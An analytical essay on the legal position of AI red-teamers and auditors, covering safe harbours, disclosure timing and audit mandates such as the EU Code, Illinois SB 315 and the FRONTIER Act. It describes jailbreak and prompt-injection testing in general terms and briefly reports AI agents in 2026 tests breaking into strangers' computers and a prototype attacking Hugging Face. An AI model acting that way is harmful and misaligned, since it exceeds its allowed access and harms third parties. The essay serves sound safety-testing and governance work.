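British law makes it illegal to create or possess child sexual abuse images, whether or not AI was involved. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that developers and child-protection charities therefore had to rely on indirect methods instead of testing models directly. They could check whether a model can depict both children and adult nudity, on the theory that it could then combine them, or remove one of the two from the training data. But *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual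 Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) quotes a researcher whose team filtered out about 94% of the training data for one concept, such as children, and found that the model could still produce a combination such as a child wearing glasses.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to create defences for people the government has authorised to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The defences can cover child abuse imagery, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without their consent. They can also cover written advice on abusing children, so they matter for text models too. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it.

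This section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only lets ministers make regulations. A tester has no defence until the regulations exist and the government has authorised that tester. AISI expects the government to authorise "a small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities. An academic working alone is unlikely to be authorised.

Section 72 of the same Act creates a new offence that could catch auditors who fine-tune models. Making, adapting or possessing a tool designed for creating child abuse images would carry a maximum of five years in prison. The section had not come into force by August 2026. The UK government (2026) says in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. A general helpful-only model would probably fall outside it. But an auditor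 who trained a model to be as dangerous as possible in this area, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss for biology, would be doing what the section forbids and would need an authorisation first.

In the United States the law is less clear and, for testers, arguably worse. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, explains that some AI-generated abuse imagery is constitutionally protected speech and some is not. A tester can't know in advance which kind a model will produce. Mithani reports that companies and researchers who test models for this material have no federal protection. Arkansas law has an exception for such testing, but it does not protect anyone from federal charges. An engineer at Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, told Mithani that its staff would do more of this testing if they knew which parts were legal.

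Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour for this kind of testing. The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute, much as it did for security research in 2022, but it could later withdraw the letter. To stop offenders from posing as testers, she suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors. Excluding uninvited researchers would be a real loss, but it is easier to justify here than for other kinds of testing because of what the tests may produce.

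There seems to be no federal bill for such a safe harbour. The closest is a bipartisan Senate bill on removing abuse material from training data. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training data*, it would protect companies that follow its guidelines in good faith. Red-teamers could not safely assume that the bill would cover them, because they attack finished models rather than screen datasets. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for states to create a good-faith safe harbour for preventing abuse material, but a state law would not remove the federal risk.

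Tests for weapons knowledge raise a milder version of the same problem. In Britain, collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist carries up to 15 years in prison, and a detailed answer from Heron about spreading a virus might count as such information. But the law has a defence of reasonable excuse, which expressly includes academic research.

### How these laws apply to particular tests

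Suppose a researcher uses their own paid account to jailbreak Heron and saves the answers. If the answers are legal to possess, the researcher has probably broken the contract but no criminal law. In the United States, *Van Buren* and the Copyright Office's 2024 decision both favour the researcher. In Britain, the company's consent to ordinary use makes a prosecution unlikely, though no court seems to have ruled on a jailbreak. The legal risk increases if the company bans the researcher by name and they return under another name.

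A researcher testing for bias can also usually work through an ordinary account. In the nearest American case, *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to look for racial discrimination, in breach of the sites' terms. A federal judge concluded that this would not violate the CFAA. The gap in protection matters when the researcher has to do more than ask the system questions, such as decrypt an app or enter a restricted system. They then can't rely on exemptions and policies written for security research, even though they may be just as careful as a security researcher and the flaw may affect more people.

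Extracting another user's data is much riskier. If a hidden instruction makes Heron reveal a stranger's private files, the researcher has obtained information that was off limits, which is close to the conduct *Van Buren* left illegal. The Justice Department's policy might protect them if they were looking for a security flaw and took care to avoid harm, but the Computer Misuse Act has no equivalent. The researcher can prove the same flaw by opening two accounts and using one to try to extract data from the other, though they should still get permission first if the test breaks into a restricted area. A model may also output a stranger's phone number that it memorised in training. The researcher has not entered anyone's account to get it, so the main legal concern is how they store and publish the personal information.

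The hardest case is an invited auditor whose AI agent enters a stranger's computer, as happened in several tests in 2026. The developer's permission doesn't protect the auditor, because a developer can't consent on behalf of the stranger. The auditor's best protection is their state of mind, because the CFAA requires intentional access and the Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. An auditor who sincerely believed the test was isolated probably meets neither condition.

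That argument becomes weaker if the auditor sees the agent attacking a real company and lets it continue. It also does not prevent the victim from suing for negligence, which requires carelessness but not guilty intent. After the July incidents, an auditor would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an attack. The planned British defence would be little use here even to an accredited tester, because it requires people to do the work personally, and The Record found that the government had not addressed whether an AI agent's work would count.

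## Safe harbours for good-faith testing

A company can remove much of the legal risk to uninvited researchers by giving them permission in advance. A legal safe harbour is a promise or rule that good-faith testing will not lead to legal action. A technical safe harbour is a promise that the company will not suspend or block a researcher's account for such testing.

If Heron's developer offers only a legal safe harbour, it won't sue a researcher who finds that Heron gives dangerous medical advice in Yoruba, but it can still close their account. The researcher then can't check whether Heron makes the same mistake in Igbo, or whether a later update fixes it. If the developer offers only a technical safe harbour, the researcher keeps the account but could be sued once the findings are published. A cautious university might stop the project before it starts because of that risk.

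### The 2024 proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should protect good-faith researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. They reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. None fully protected outside safety research. Anthropic and Meta promised not to sue people who looked for traditional security flaws, but each reserved the right to decide alone who had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to cover academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. They found an appeals process for suspended accounts at only three companies.

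Researchers knew of suspensions over public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved. They describe one case, that of an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

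The evidence of self-censorship is weaker because Longpre and colleagues drew it from informal discussions among themselves and with other colleagues. Some researchers waited until somebody else had tried similar work. Others chose less sensitive subjects, such as text instead of images, or shared their results only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone whom fear had stopped from doing the research, so it can't show how much research never happened. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that less established researchers also worry about their chances of getting a job at these companies. A safe harbour can't remove that fear, because a promise not to sue researchers doesn't oblige a company to hire them.

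Longpre and colleagues drafted commitments for companies to adopt:

| Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
|---|---|
| Make no claim under section 1201 for getting around technical protections | Never restrict research because it may hurt the company's interests |
| Treat the research as authorised under the CFAA | Have independent reviewers help decide who gets research access, and decide promptly |
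| Waive any terms of use that forbid the research | Offer a transparent appeal when an account is suspended |
| Make it known that the research was in good faith if somebody else sues | Restore accounts suspended over good-faith research |

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not disrupt the service, destroy data or harm users. If they came across somebody's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They could still try to make the model produce things that the company's usage policy forbids, if this was legal.

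In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbours for good-faith testing. Almost a year later, Klyman and colleagues wrote that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

### What developers promise now

The largest developers now want to hear about jailbreaks, but few clearly promise to protect the people who find them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) does not list red-teaming or adversarial testing of its models among the work it covers, but it gives an address for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic's May 2026 bug bounty rules follow the same pattern. Anthropic promises not to sue people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. A researcher who emails Anthropic a jailbreak is therefore doing what the company asked, but without clear protection for the work that produced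 it. Anthropic runs a separate programme for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request.

SpaceXSI, the developer of Grok, formerly called xAI, has the strictest rules. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since August, bans "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection". Only members of an official red team and people with the company's written consent may get around its safeguards. An earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, required the company's "official blessing", so researchers now at least know what kind of proof they need. Yet in a security notice that ran until June 2026, xAI asked people to send jailbreaks to its safety team.

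OpenAI has been more generous. By mid-2024 it was offering safe harbour for research on model behaviour that followed its bug bounty rules, even though it rarely paid for such findings. In March 2026 it opened a public bounty for safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks a customer's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks don't qualify, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for them on subjects such as biological risk. The announcement covers rewards, not legal protection, so a researcher who wants to rely on the 2024 promise should ask OpenAI to confirm that it still applies.

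Google's usage policy for generative AI makes an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024). At that time Google did not pay for jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox, who both work there, explain that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, that it is hard to tell whether two people have found the same one, and that there may be infinitely many. These are sensible reasons not to pay researchers, but they don't justify withholding legal protection. Two reports of the same jailbreak would make it harder for Google to decide whom to pay, but would give it no more reason to sue either researcher.

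In early 2024, Meta's safe harbour covered testing for privacy and security flaws in its Llama 2 model, such as ways to extract the training data. Researchers could also download Llama 2 and test it on their own computers. This required no account that Meta could suspend, but Meta could still withdraw their licence.

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a broader promise that combines both kinds of safe harbour. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against independent outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public, use their findings as a threat or ignore the company's disclosure procedure. But companies make this promise alongside a commitment to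 give selected evaluators free access, so a researcher with an ordinary customer account can't count on it.

### HackerOne's standard text

HackerOne runs a platform where companies invite people to look for flaws in their systems, often for a reward. In January 2026 it announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the safe harbor was needed because the Justice Department's 2022 policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

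HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith research as testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The tester must try to avoid harming anyone and use the findings mainly to make the system or its users safer. The addition of "unintended outcome" is important because it extends the definition to faults such as racial bias. Testers may fall outside the definition if they demand payment before handing over the findings or copy the system to build a competing product.

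A company that adopts the statement agrees to:

- exempt the researcher, to a limited extent, from terms of use that would get in the way
- take no legal action and make no report against the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections
- make it known that the research was in good faith, if somebody else sues and the researcher asks for help

The company makes no promise about accounts, so it could adopt the statement and still ban a researcher the next day. The protection also applies to research "reported to us while this program is active", which might not cover someone who tests Heron for a month, finds nothing wrong and reports nothing. A careful researcher would therefore report negative results too.

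A safe harbour involves no payment, unlike a bug bounty, in which a company offers money for particular kinds of flaw. A company can offer either without the other, and adopting HackerOne's statement does not expand the list of systems that researchers may test. A safe harbour also differs from OpenAI's network of chosen red-teamers. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI assigns the network's work and that some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year.

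It is unclear which developers have adopted the statement. HackerOne puts a badge on adopters' pages, but its announcement named none. The announcement listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but Anthropic's bounty rules from four months later contain only the company's own, narrower promise. According to HackerOne, new programmes get its older safe harbour for security research automatically, but companies have to switch on the AI safe harbour themselves.

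HackerOne also sells AI red-teaming, so it benefits when more companies open their systems to testers. Its claim that the framework "removes that friction" is marketing until researchers report that they feel safer. The framework's wording is still useful, and a developer could make the same promises without buying anything from HackerOne.

### Testing the argument

The argument for safe harbours has four premises:

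1. Outsiders find serious flaws in AI products that are already on the market.
2. Fear of losing an account or facing a lawsuit prevents some of this work.
3. A promise from the company would remove much of the fear.
4. The promise would not make misuse much easier.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Longpre and colleagues list many examples, including researchers who got past GPT-4's refusals with less common languages and others who removed a model's safety training through the company's own fine-tuning service. The second premise is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect is. Besides the suspensions, Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying the social network X because they feared a lawsuit.

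Whether the third premise holds depends on who might take legal action against the researcher. A company can't order a prosecutor to drop a case, but it can authorise access to its own systems under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. GitHub, the code-hosting company, tells researchers in its bug bounty programme that it considers their work "authorized" under that law. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that such work was unauthorised. Longpre and colleagues accept that governments would have to provide any protection for testing that involves material that is illegal to create.

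The developer's safe-harbour promise doesn't bind other companies either. If a test of Heron reaches another firm's calendar app, that firm can still sue the researcher. Heron's developer can only explain that the researcher acted in good faith, which may help in court but doesn't cover the researcher's legal fees.

A promise of safe harbour also does little to reassure researchers if the company alone decides who qualifies. HackerOne advises companies and researchers to agree on whether research was done in good faith, to fall back on accepted practice if they can't, and never to withdraw protection retroactively. This is good advice, but it appears in HackerOne's guidance and not in the statement that companies adopt, so researchers should check whether a company's own policy includes it.

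The fourth premise is strong for legal safe harbours. Longpre and colleagues propose judging good faith afterwards, by what the researcher did. Someone who uses Heron to write fraudulent emails can call it research, but they will have harmed people and will have no flaw report to show, so they gain almost nothing from the safe harbour.

Technical safe harbours are harder to protect from misuse, because the company has to decide about an account before the research is finished. If a filter flags 300 questions about viruses in one evening, the company can't wait three months to see whether a paper appears. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register in advance, giving their institution, account key, subject and timetable. When a filter flags an account, the company looks for a registration and can suspend the account if there is none. Otherwise, it checks that the institution is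 recognised, that the questions fit the plan and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules. If it still has concerns, it can suspend the account and send its reasons to the researcher's supervisor.

The company would judge good faith provisionally from the researcher's plan, then properly from their conduct. A criminal could still invent a plan or steal a registered researcher's key, but the company can limit the damage by leaving its filters on. This rarely interferes with the research, because most uninvited testers want to know whether the filters work.

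Longpre and colleagues want universities and nonprofits to vouch for researchers so that companies can't favour their friends, but this doesn't fully solve the problems with registration. The artist whom Midjourney kept suspending might have failed a check for affiliation with a recognised institution. Registration also tells the company what a critic is investigating. Registration makes sense as a way to avoid automatic suspension, but companies shouldn't make it a condition of legal protection, because they can judge well enough afterwards whether a researcher qualifies.

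### Reopening a banned account

Suppose the company bans a researcher for jailbreaking Heron, and the researcher opens a second account under another email address to finish the study. They may well meet HackerOne's definition of good faith, because they are still testing for flaws and trying not to harm anyone. But a general promise to researchers probably doesn't override a decision to exclude one of them by name, and the explicit ban increases the legal risk under *Power Ventures*. HackerOne advises researchers to ask the company before doing anything doubtful, which clearly includes opening a new account after a ban.

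The lack of a technical safe harbour does the most harm when a company suspends a researcher's account. Under the 2024 proposal, the researcher could appeal, and the company would have to restore the account if the work had been in good faith. Without an appeals process, an honest researcher must either abandon the study or continue it in a way that looks like evading the suspension.

Safe harbours may apply differently to ban evasion when the researcher is testing the ban itself. OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty accepts reports of ways to evade suspensions and bans. A researcher who opens a second account to show that a ban can be evaded, reports it and stops has a much better claim to protection than one who uses the second account to continue other work.

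### Reporting flaws and publishing before a fix

In coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security, the researcher tells the company about a flaw and gives it time to respond before publishing. AI makes both steps harder. Brown and Jaycox describe staff at Google who could not tell whether a report was wrong or the fault appeared only about once in a hundred attempts. Someone testing for a fault that appears 1% of the time has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and needs about 300 attempts to reach 95%. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts attacks that hijack an agent only if they work at least half the time. A hijack that works once in a hundred attempts would not qualify, though an attacker who tried it on a million agents would succeed about 10,000 times.

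According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic said in 2026 that there was no common standard for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

HackerOne lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, among the recommendations behind its framework. The paper proposes that researchers use a standard report form and follow standard rules of engagement, so that companies can reproduce and rank flaws more easily. It recommends that developers accept reports of many kinds of flaw, not only security bugs, and protect the people who send them. It also proposes a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Without such a system, a researcher has to find out where to report the flaw to each company and follow each company's rules.

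The rules on when to publish already differ widely. The table includes the terms of OpenAI's original bug bounty, as SiliconANGLE (2023) described them.

| Rule | When the researcher may publish the details |
|---|---|
| Proposal by Longpre and colleagues | After an agreed period, usually 90 days |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | After Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Google, according to Brown and Jaycox | After reasonable notice |
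| OpenAI in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE | After OpenAI gives permission, which it aimed to do within 90 days |
| EU *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | After the company's disclosure process, which normally can't hold up publication for more than 30 business days |

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak of Heron on 1 March. If they publish the working prompt on 2 March, they fall outside every rule in the table. If they hear nothing and publish on 31 May, they meet the 90-day standard but break Anthropic's rule, which sets no deadline for the company's confirmation. Anthropic writes that it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. A deadline would make that commitment much firmer.

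A fixed period is also better than a duty to wait for a fix. Brown and Jaycox admit that completely fixing jailbreaks may be impossible, so a researcher who had to wait for a complete fix might never publish. If the working prompt would still help somebody do serious harm after 90 days, the researcher can withhold it and publish how often Heron failed and what kinds of request got through.

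## What laws and voluntary commitments require

An invited auditor's access usually depends on a contract that the developer can decline to sign. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models, and in January 2028 Illinois will become the first American state to require developers to hire an outside auditor. Until then, auditors in the United States depend mostly on voluntary arrangements.

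### Compliance audits and tests of the model

These rules use similar words for very different kinds of work. Suppose Heron's developer promises in its published safety framework to test each new model on 50 questions about biological weapons, and not to release any model that gets more than 30 right.

A compliance audit checks whether the company kept that promise. The auditor would read the test logs, find out who approved the release and interview staff, but might never send Heron a question. The company would pass even if the 50 questions had little to do with making a weapon.

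A test of the model measures what Heron can do, regardless of the framework. Some rules require an assessment of adequacy, which evaluates whether the framework would keep the danger acceptably low if everyone followed it. The assessor has to judge the questions and the limit of 30, and would probably also want to run some tests.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, but it lets developers do this themselves. Companies can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have both their own staff and qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter in 2025, while Meta refused to sign the Code.

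A company can skip the required outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the company looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

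The Code's terms fall under the three headings that Charnock and colleagues later used for their access levels:

- **Access** can include activations, gradients, word probabilities and versions of the model with fewer safeguards.
- **Information** can include the model's standing instructions, relevant training data, test questions and earlier results.
- **Time** should be enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days.

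Most of this depends on what is appropriate for the risk and the method, which the company judges first. Heron's developer could argue that someone testing the model's knowledge of viruses does not need gradients. The Code therefore gives auditors a good basis for negotiation, but no fixed list of things to demand.

Companies also agree that after releasing a model, they will give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards. This part of the Code also includes the promise not to retaliate against evaluators.

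As far as confidentiality allows, the company must include any available reports from its outside evaluators in the file it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The public may get only a summary. A company isn't fined just for breaking the Code, but it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### The Commission's own powers

The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself. It can do so when a company's documents aren't enough to judge whether the company complies, or to investigate a serious risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, so an academic could test Heron under the Commission's legal authority.

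The Commission can ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording doesn't mention model weights, activations or fine-tuning, so a company might dispute a request for them. The Future of Life Institute's argument that regulators need the weights is most relevant to this gap in the wording.

A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can make the company reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market.

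These powers are strong, but the Commission decides whether to use them. A developer doesn't have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its findings.

### Illinois and the other states

The earlier US state laws, in California and New York, generally rely on what developers report about themselves, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois has added independent verification. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two states.

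Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It applies to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect a year later. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

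The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires the developer to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The auditor then checks every year whether the developer complies. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes that the Act also has rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results.

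This is a compliance audit, which could catch a company that skipped its own tests, but the Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the model. The maximum fine for a first violation amounts to no more than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter a company more than the fine.

Three measures in California and Virginia focus on auditors, but none requires developers to give them access. According to Transparency Coalition, which advised on some of these measures, California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for outside verifiers. AB 1405 creates a state register and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. How much that restricts independent researchers will depend on what counts as an audit. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of licensing, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

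### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two levels of outside review for companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the previous three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
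| Outside review | Yearly compliance audit | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed body |

A company must exceed both amounts to qualify, so one that spent $5 billion on a model but had sold almost nothing would face neither kind of review.

The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its framework, describes any important departures and assesses internal controls. The licensed assessor has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. That would cover systems such as the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

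The yearly auditor and the licensed assessor would both get timely access to whatever records, staff and systems are reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted documents. The company could make the yearly auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. It would have less freedom to restrict the licensed assessor, because any restrictions must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The assessor's report must also describe any important limits on what they could see.

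The bill's rules on access don't mention fine-tuning, activations or helpful-only models. A compliance auditor would struggle to argue that they need Heron's gradients, but an assessor judging whether Heron's safeguards are adequate would have a much better case for a helpful-only version. The government could settle some of these questions when it sets minimum requirements for assessments.

The assessor would report at least every six months, and the process would run as follows:

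1. The government and the company receive the report at the same time, so the company can't edit it before officials see it.
2. The company has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems.
3. The assessor has another seven days to say whether that plan is good enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Officials who think a redaction goes too far can ask for a review.

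If the assessor decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, they must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains that the Secretary could then suspend the model, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying the suspension. Refusing the assessor access could cost up to $1 million a day.

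The weakest part of the bill is its standard for mitigation. It treats mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assessors have no established way to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about Heron from the same evidence.

The bill would also protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless they committed wilful misconduct. This would do little to protect an auditor whose test damaged one small company, because the provision covers harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The sponsors' summary lists no safe harbour for uninvited researchers.

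Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July and lists no later action by September. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

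Passing the federal bill could also cancel the Illinois audit requirement before audits begin. The bill would stop states from imposing their own auditing duties for catastrophic risk, and the sponsors' summary lists the Illinois law as one it targets. The Office of Rep. Obernolte, the lead sponsor, says a single national standard would avoid differing state rules. Some companies would then avoid review. For example, a developer with yearly revenue of $600 million that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an auditor under the Illinois law but not under the federal one.

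### The June executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 covers testing by the government, not by private auditors. Newsday (2026) reports that the order sets up a framework for federal officials to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers can choose whether to take part. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

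According to EY, several leading developers had already voluntarily agreed in May to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access for this kind of testing.

A full month is longer than the 20 working days in the EU Code, but "up to" a month could mean much less. Outsiders also can't easily find out what the tests involve. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the confidential framework behind the order. Test questions about weapons have to stay secret, but that is a poor reason to hide which versions of a model the government receives or what it does when it finds a problem.

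### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord on 29 September that calls for a private auditor. Mascellino describes the four layers of control they agreed to. The companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports.

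The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. But the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

On 3 December, the companies agreed to deadlines of 31 December for forming the internal team and hiring the outside auditor, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards for their controls. The board committees will "aim to" meet by the same January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors may therefore start examining the companies' controls a month before the companies settle the minimum standards for those controls.

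The statement says the auditors will "monitor model safety", but under the accord their task is to assess whether the controls work. Readers of the statement might therefore expect the auditors to test the model, when a company could satisfy the accord with something close to a compliance audit.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. The accord also gives auditors no stated right to a helpful-only model or to internal logs, and the announced commitments don't include a public report. Stan adds that the companies have set no date for finishing the audits.

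### The rules side by side

| Rule and who it covers | What the outsider checks | Access | When | What the public gets | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: companies that signed | The model | Whatever is appropriate to the risk and method | Before release, with some access afterwards | A summary, where needed | No fine under the Code itself |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose developers | The model or compliance with the Act | Interfaces, other technical tools and source code | When the Commission asks | No report required | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
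| Illinois SB 315: revenue above $500 million | Compliance | Set by the Act | Yearly from 2028 | Audit results, under rules in the Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): large developers | Compliance with the company's framework | Necessary records, staff and systems | Yearly | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): very large developers | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | The same, with narrower restrictions | Continuing, with a report at least every six months | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million a day |
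| June order: companies that volunteer | The model's national security risks | Early access on confidential terms | Up to a month before release | No public report announced | No penalty for staying out |
| White House accord: six signatories | Whether the company's controls work | No terms announced | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | No public report announced | No legal penalty |

The American laws and bills focus on the company's conduct. The EU Code calls more directly for outsiders to test the model, but it binds only companies that choose to sign it. The two approaches can reinforce each other. If Heron's developer promises outside testing in its framework, a compliance auditor in Illinois can check whether the testing happened, although the developer could avoid this check by leaving the promise out.

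### Whether access should be compulsory

The best argument for compulsory access is that a company can withdraw voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient. AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, and METR's investigators worried that their Hugging Face report would make another invitation less likely. A legal right of access would remove much of that worry. It would also cover companies that never volunteer, which may be the ones that most need an audit.

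Supporters of voluntary access can reply that nobody yet knows exactly what to require. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure. A law that prescribed today's tests might keep auditors running them long after models had learned to recognise them. Opponents of regulation also fear that it would slow American companies down, a concern that led Trump to postpone an earlier version of the June order.

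Voluntary arrangements have also produced some of the deepest access so far. METR and Redwood Research received more than a thousand transcripts of OpenAI's agents, and Apollo Research examined checkpoints and training data, though no American law required this access. Both sides could adjust the terms as they learned what the auditors needed, which is much harder to do with a statute. A company that has to admit an auditor may also offer only the access its lawyers think is required.

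These are good reasons to keep detailed test methods out of legislation, but they don't justify letting a company refuse an audit. A law can require developers to admit an auditor, hand over the evidence behind their safety claims and let the auditor report anything the developer refused to provide, while leaving the choice of tests to the auditor. Whether the auditor can fine-tune the model or see its activations could depend on the claim under review, since not every audit needs that access.

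Compliance audits are the easiest kind to require now, because checking records against a written promise takes less new science than measuring a model's dangers. On their own, though, they give companies a reason to promise little. Heron's developer would almost certainly pass if it replaced its limit of 30 correct answers with a promise to "consider test results carefully". The FRONTIER Act would address this by letting the government set minimum requirements for frameworks, and any state that relies on compliance audits needs a similar rule.

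## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

A law can stop a company from refusing an audit and still let it pick the gentlest auditor available. Independence has at least five parts, and an auditor can have some without the others:

- **Selection:** who picks the auditor, and who can replace them
- **Payment:** who pays, and whether the amount could depend on the findings
- **Scope:** who decides what the auditor examines
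- **Publication:** who can cut, delay or block the report
- **Future business:** what the auditor could gain or lose from the company later

METR is only partly independent of Anthropic. Donations fund METR, so Anthropic has no fee to withhold. But Anthropic chose METR, can remove non-public information from its reports and decides whether to invite it back. Accenture is less independent than METR in terms of payment and future business, because Anthropic pays it and, as Stanciuc reports, it is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

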